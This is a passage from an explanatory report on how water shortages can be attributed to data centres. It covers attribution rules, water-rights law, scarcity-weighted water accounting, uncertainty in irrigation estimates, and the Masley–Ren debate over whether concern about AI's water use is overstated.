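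The "but for" rule, which comes from legal tests of causation, assigns each user the amount by which the gap would shrink if that user were removed. Consumption would fall to 16 without the farms and to 91 without the city, and either drop would close the gap. The farms and the city therefore each account for all 6 units, and the three users' shares add up to 13. A campaigner can truthfully say that the basin would have no shortage but for its farms, and a farmer can say the same of the city. These shares show whether removing one user would close the gap, but they should not be added together or presented as slices of it.

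Assessing projects one at a time can also hide their combined effect. If ten data centres are built one after another and each adds 1 unit to the gap, together they raise it from 5 to 15. Akinade and colleagues criticise permit systems for assessing each project separately. They point out that a new data centre in a basin with a limited supply adds demand and also changes how much water is left for everyone else.

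### How the law divides a shortage

In much of the western United States, the law ranks water users by seniority. Each water right carries the date when its first holder began to use the water, and in a shortage the holders of the newest rights must stop first. If the farms in the invented basin have the oldest rights and the data centre the newest, the data centre loses its 1 unit, the city loses 5 and the farms lose nothing. The order-of-arrival rule gives the same result, but the law uses seniority only to decide who loses water, not who caused the shortage.

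Most data centres have no water right of their own because they buy from a city utility. They therefore have the same priority as the city, which decides how to divide any cut among its customers. A company can also buy an old water right from a farmer and, if the state approves the transfer, keep its original priority date. A new data centre may then receive water before a century-old town.

Eastern states mostly follow a different system, in which everyone who owns land along a river may make reasonable use of its water. No owner has priority, so owners tend to come closer to sharing a shortage. Groundwater often has separate rules. In either system, the rights a state has granted can total more than the sustainable supply, so an aquifer can shrink even when every user is acting legally.

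### Distant power plants and farms that make way

The invented basin leaves out the water that power plants use. Siddik, Shehabi and Marston (2021), in *The environmental footprint of data centers in the United States*, used 2018 data to trace data centres' water to its likely sources. They assigned each site to a part of the electricity grid, and then to the power plants that supplied that part. About three quarters of the water went to generating electricity. Directly or indirectly, data centres drew on 90% of the country's watersheds. Even for cooling, about 13% of the water came from outside the sub-basin where the servers stood.

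A data centre's contribution therefore has to be worked out basin by basin. Suppose the power plants that supply the invented data centre consume 3 units of water. They add nothing to any gap if they draw on a river with water to spare, but if their basin is already short, they add 3 units, three times what the data centre adds in its own basin. Rosa and Sangiorgio treat electricity generation as a separate water user, so an analyst who assigns this water to data centres must subtract it from the power sector to avoid counting it twice.

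A data centre can also make the gap smaller. Before it arrived, the farms and the city consumed 105 units and the gap was 5. If its owner pays farmers to stop irrigating fields that consume 3 units, and the data centre consumes 1 unit, total consumption falls to 103 and the gap to 3. This works only if the fields stay unirrigated and nobody else takes the water. Farmers elsewhere may also grow the lost crops, and if they do so in another dry basin, part of the gap moves there.

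### Weighting water by local scarcity

A simple total of litres counts water from the Great Lakes and water from Arizona equally. To correct for this, Siddik and colleagues used a method called AWARE, which gives each litre more weight the less water remains in its basin, per unit of area, after the needs of people and ecosystems are met. If a basin has a tenth of the average amount left, a litre consumed there counts as ten.

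American data centres consumed 513 billion litres of water in 2018, or 1,290 billion when weighted by local water scarcity. Cooling made up a quarter of the volume but more than 40% of the weighted total, because data centres were, on average, in drier places than the power plants that supplied them.

The West and Southwest had about 20% of the servers. They supplied 20% of the cooling water and 30% of the water for electricity, but accounted for 70% of the weighted total. These shares imply that a litre from these regions counted about six times as much as a litre from elsewhere.

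Some of that difference may come from the method. Siddik and colleagues assumed that every data centre evaporates 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, although many in the desert use dry cooling. They also assigned all of a reservoir's evaporation to the dam's main purpose, which makes hydropower's water use appear especially high in the hot Southwest. The data also predate the boom in AI data centres.

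The weights depend on judgement too. In *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*, Farid, Towkee and Nasreen (2026) simulated a system that sends AI requests to places with more water. A request's water use, weighted by local water stress, varied almost twelvefold between data centres. They calculated the weights by doubling the Aqueduct atlas's stress score, which runs from 0 to 5, and adding 1, so the weights run from 1 to 11. Without the doubling, the highest weight would be 6, and the differences between sites would be much smaller.

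Weighted litres cannot be divided by the 457.9 cubic kilometres because they are not volumes of water. They are better suited to comparing locations. Siddik and colleagues found that nearly a fifth of the sub-basins in the quarter with the lowest water use were also in the worst quarter for scarcity, so a company that looked only for the lowest water use could easily choose one of them. Placing new servers only where both scarcity and carbon emissions were low would cut their weighted water use by 90%, although the researchers warn that concentrating them in so few areas could strain local water and power systems.

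### Nobody knows exactly how much water farms use

All these rules require an estimate of what the other users consume. Irrigation, the largest of them, is also among the hardest to measure. Arnald Puy of the University of Birmingham in England has led several studies of how reliable the estimates are.

*Irrigated areas drive irrigation water withdrawals* (Puy, Borgonovo and colleagues, 2021) compared eight global computer models and two datasets based on FAO figures. Although the models simulate crops, weather and soil in great detail, the area of irrigated land alone explained roughly 70 to 95% of the differences between countries' withdrawals in Africa, Asia and the Americas. The models all take that area from the same FAO map, so they can all be wrong even when they agree.

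Other maps give very different areas. *The delusive accuracy of global irrigation water withdrawal estimates* (Puy, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) reports that India has between 15 and 88 million hectares of irrigated land, depending on the map, and China between 43 and 74 million. The paper also calculates how much water farmers would withdraw for wheat on a single January day in one grid cell in Uvalde County, Texas. The usual method, with one fixed value for each input, gave 8,600 cubic metres. Varying the inputs within plausible limits gave results from 1,400 to 40,000 cubic metres. The difference is about 39 million litres, twice what Google's Council Bluffs campus withdraws on an average day.

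The best-known irrigation statistic, that farming accounts for 70% of the world's freshwater withdrawals, also has weak support. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy and others, 2025) traced the citations in more than 2,900 documents. About 60% of the citation chains ended in a document that either did not contain the figure or gave neither data nor a source for it. Some writers had also presented the share of withdrawals as a share of consumption. The University of Birmingham's *Widely cited stat on global water and food security ‘hearsay’ and fragile* describes the use of the figure as "hearsay".

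The 70% figure may be roughly right. Across combinations of the available datasets and models, irrigation's share ranged from 45 to 90%, but 95% of the results fell between 70 and 85%. Estimates of the volume withdrawn for irrigation are much less certain, ranging from 1,000 to 5,000 cubic kilometres a year.

That spread of 4,000 cubic kilometres is about 170 times the 23.7 that Xylem and Global Water Intelligence estimate for all withdrawals by data centres, chip factories and the power plants that supply them. The first section's two estimates of irrigation's water consumption, 1,200 and 1,800 cubic kilometres, differ by about 65 times the 9.3 that the United Nations University estimates data centres consume. Published estimates of the gap range from 408 to 525, a difference of more than twelve times that 9.3. If data centres stopped using water, the change would be far too small to detect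 in any of these totals.

In a single basin, the uncertainty can be large enough to make it unclear whether a gap exists. The table repeats the invented example with different values for the farms' actual water use.

| Farms' use | Gap | Data centre's part, in proportion | Data centre's part, as last arrival | Data centre's part, averaged over orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
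| 90 | 6 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 16 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.50 |

An 11% error in the estimate of farm water use can erase the estimated shortage or almost triple it. But if the basin was already short before the data centre arrived, each litre the data centre uses still adds a litre to the shortage. A council considering a permit therefore needs to know whether there is already a shortage and how much water the data centre will use, but not exactly how much the farms use.

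### The case that the concern is overstated

Andy Masley, an American writer, has made the best-known case that people worry too much about AI's water use. WIRED (2025) describes Masley as the head of an effective altruism organisation in Washington. Masley also found a units error in the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. The book compared a planned Chilean data centre's water use with that of the local population, and the error appears to have made the ratio about a thousand times too high.

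According to Masley's *The AI Water Issue Is Fake*, American data centres consumed about 50 million gallons (190 million litres) of water a day on site in 2023, which was 0.04% of the country's freshwater consumption and 3% of what its golf industry consumed. AI accounted for perhaps a fifth of the data centres' total. By 2030, on-site consumption by all data centres might reach 0.12% of the country's freshwater consumption, about as much water as 1% of its irrigated corn consumes.

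Masley puts data centres' total share at 0.2% for 2023, including power plants. That may be too low. Berkeley Lab's estimate for the same year works out at about 620 million gallons a day, or nearly 0.5%, though Masley doubts some of the assumptions behind the lab's figure for power plants.

Masley's argument about deserts is more original. He argues that a desert city needs some industry to pay for its services, and should prefer the kind that earns the most from its water. In Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, golf courses use 3.8% of the water. All of Arizona's data centres use an amount equal to 0.12% of the county's total, and they bring in about 50 times as much tax per gallon as the golf courses. If data centres outbid businesses that use more water, a city can collect more tax without using more water. As in the case of the farm that makes way, this works only if the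 other business closes or shrinks. Masley accepts that it is reasonable to worry about adding to total demand in such places.

Masley also looked for places where data centres had harmed the water supply by using too much, and found one partial example in Newton County, Georgia, where a data centre was one of several reasons for higher water bills. Masley attributes the widely reported dry wells near that site to sediment from construction, before the data centre began operating. Elsewhere, Masley argues, a large and steady customer can help a utility pay for improvements. Research on water systems links a 1% rise in output to a 0.16% fall in the cost per unit.

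Masley estimates that a chatbot prompt uses about 2 millilitres of water, including water used at power plants. The average American's food, goods, electricity and household use take about 1,600 litres a day, about the same as 800,000 prompts. In *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), an interview from July, Masley says more cautiously that 200 to 1,000 prompts would raise a person's water use and emissions by 1%. If this means 1% of a day's use, each prompt takes 16 to 80 millilitres, and ten prompts a day would add at most 0.05% to a person's water use.

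Company figures vary just as widely. Google reports 0.26 millilitres of water for a typical text prompt and the French company Mistral AI reports 45 millilitres for a query, according to *Uncovering the tangled story behind AI's water use*, an article from the American science writers' organisation CASW. In the article, Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, warns against comparing such numbers directly, because each may be correct in its own context.

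### The case that small shares mislead

Ren co-wrote *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* and has become the best-known researcher on the other side of the argument. Yet *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, which Ren also co-wrote, agrees that data centres' annual totals are fairly modest. It objects that there is no "national reservoir". Water that a golf course saves in Arizona cannot cool a data centre in Georgia, so the national percentage doesn't show whether either place has enough water.

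Even the national percentage depends on which total the analyst divides by. Han and colleagues expect data centres to account for 4 to 7% of the water consumed by customers of public systems in 2030, while Masley expects them to account for 0.12% of all the fresh water the country consumes, most of which is used on farms. Their forecasts of data centres' own consumption are closer, at 60 to 110 billion gallons a year for Han and colleagues and about 55 billion for Masley. Han and colleagues also expect data centres to account for 0.6 to 1.1% of withdrawals from public systems. This share is lower than the share of consumption because data centres evaporate about 75% of the water they take, while other customers consume only about 12%.

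Rosa and Sangiorgio's work supports a similar objection for the world as a whole. Their 457.9 cubic kilometres is a sum of local shortages, so a volume that is tiny beside the sum can be large in one basin. They also warn that even modest increases in the gap can worsen groundwater depletion and ecosystem damage. However, they were writing about climate change, and they expect 1.5 °C of warming to add 26.5 cubic kilometres, more than 100 times what data centres evaporated on site in 2025.

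Local percentages can mislead as well. Akinade and colleagues cite an estimate that withdrawing 14 million litres a day would take 0.05% of the water available from the Missouri River in a drought, but 104% of what is available from Arizona's Salt River. They also report that the combined demand of data centres in Phoenix has reached 103% of the available drought flow. Masley's figure for the surrounding county is only 0.12%, because it is measured against a much larger amount of water. If 14 million litres is 104% of the available flow, that flow is only about 13 million litres a day, while Maricopa County uses about 8 billion. Nearly all of the county's water must therefore come from sources that the river measurement leaves out. The data centres use a small share of the county's total supply, although the river could not support them by itself.

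### The premises in dispute

Masley and Ren agree that the national share is small and that a single data centre can strain a local system. Masley's percentages follow the proportional rule and compare data centres with everything else that uses water. Ren focuses more on what a new project adds to a system that may already be near its limit.

Masley disagrees with Han and colleagues about how scarce treated water is. Masley estimates that making fresh water drinkable costs about $1 per 1,000 gallons, so treating all the water that AI might use on site in 2030 would cost only $100,000 a day. Han and colleagues value the new capacity that all data centres, not just those running AI, will need by then at $7 billion to $58 billion. Their figure is the cost of plants and pipes large enough for the busiest day, while Masley's is the cost of treating an average day's water. Treatment can be cheap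 per gallon even in a town that cannot afford a bigger plant or would have to wait years for one.

Masley also takes the lack of documented harm as evidence that data centres behave like any other industry. Han and colleagues reply that where a utility has no water to offer, the company installs dry cooling, and the demand that the utility could not meet is recorded as zero. Low water use may therefore be a sign of scarcity. To Masley, dry cooling in deserts shows that companies respond to the price of water as they should. Both descriptions can fit the same building, but dry cooling puts extra load on the electricity grid, a burden that a count of litres leaves out.

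Another dispute is over who pays. Masley argues that most utilities set separate rates for households and businesses, so a data centre mainly raises prices for other businesses. How well this protects households depends on how each utility sets its rates, and it did not fully protect them in Newton County. Ren infers from Bloomberg's map of new data centres that developers gave little weight to water when choosing sites. Masley questions the map because it shows high water stress in Northern Virginia, which other sources do not.

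Masley argues only about the United States and admits to knowing less about other countries. India has more than a quarter of the world's water gap, over twice the American share. Akinade and colleagues cite an estimate that 72% of data centre capacity in China is in regions where water is scarce.
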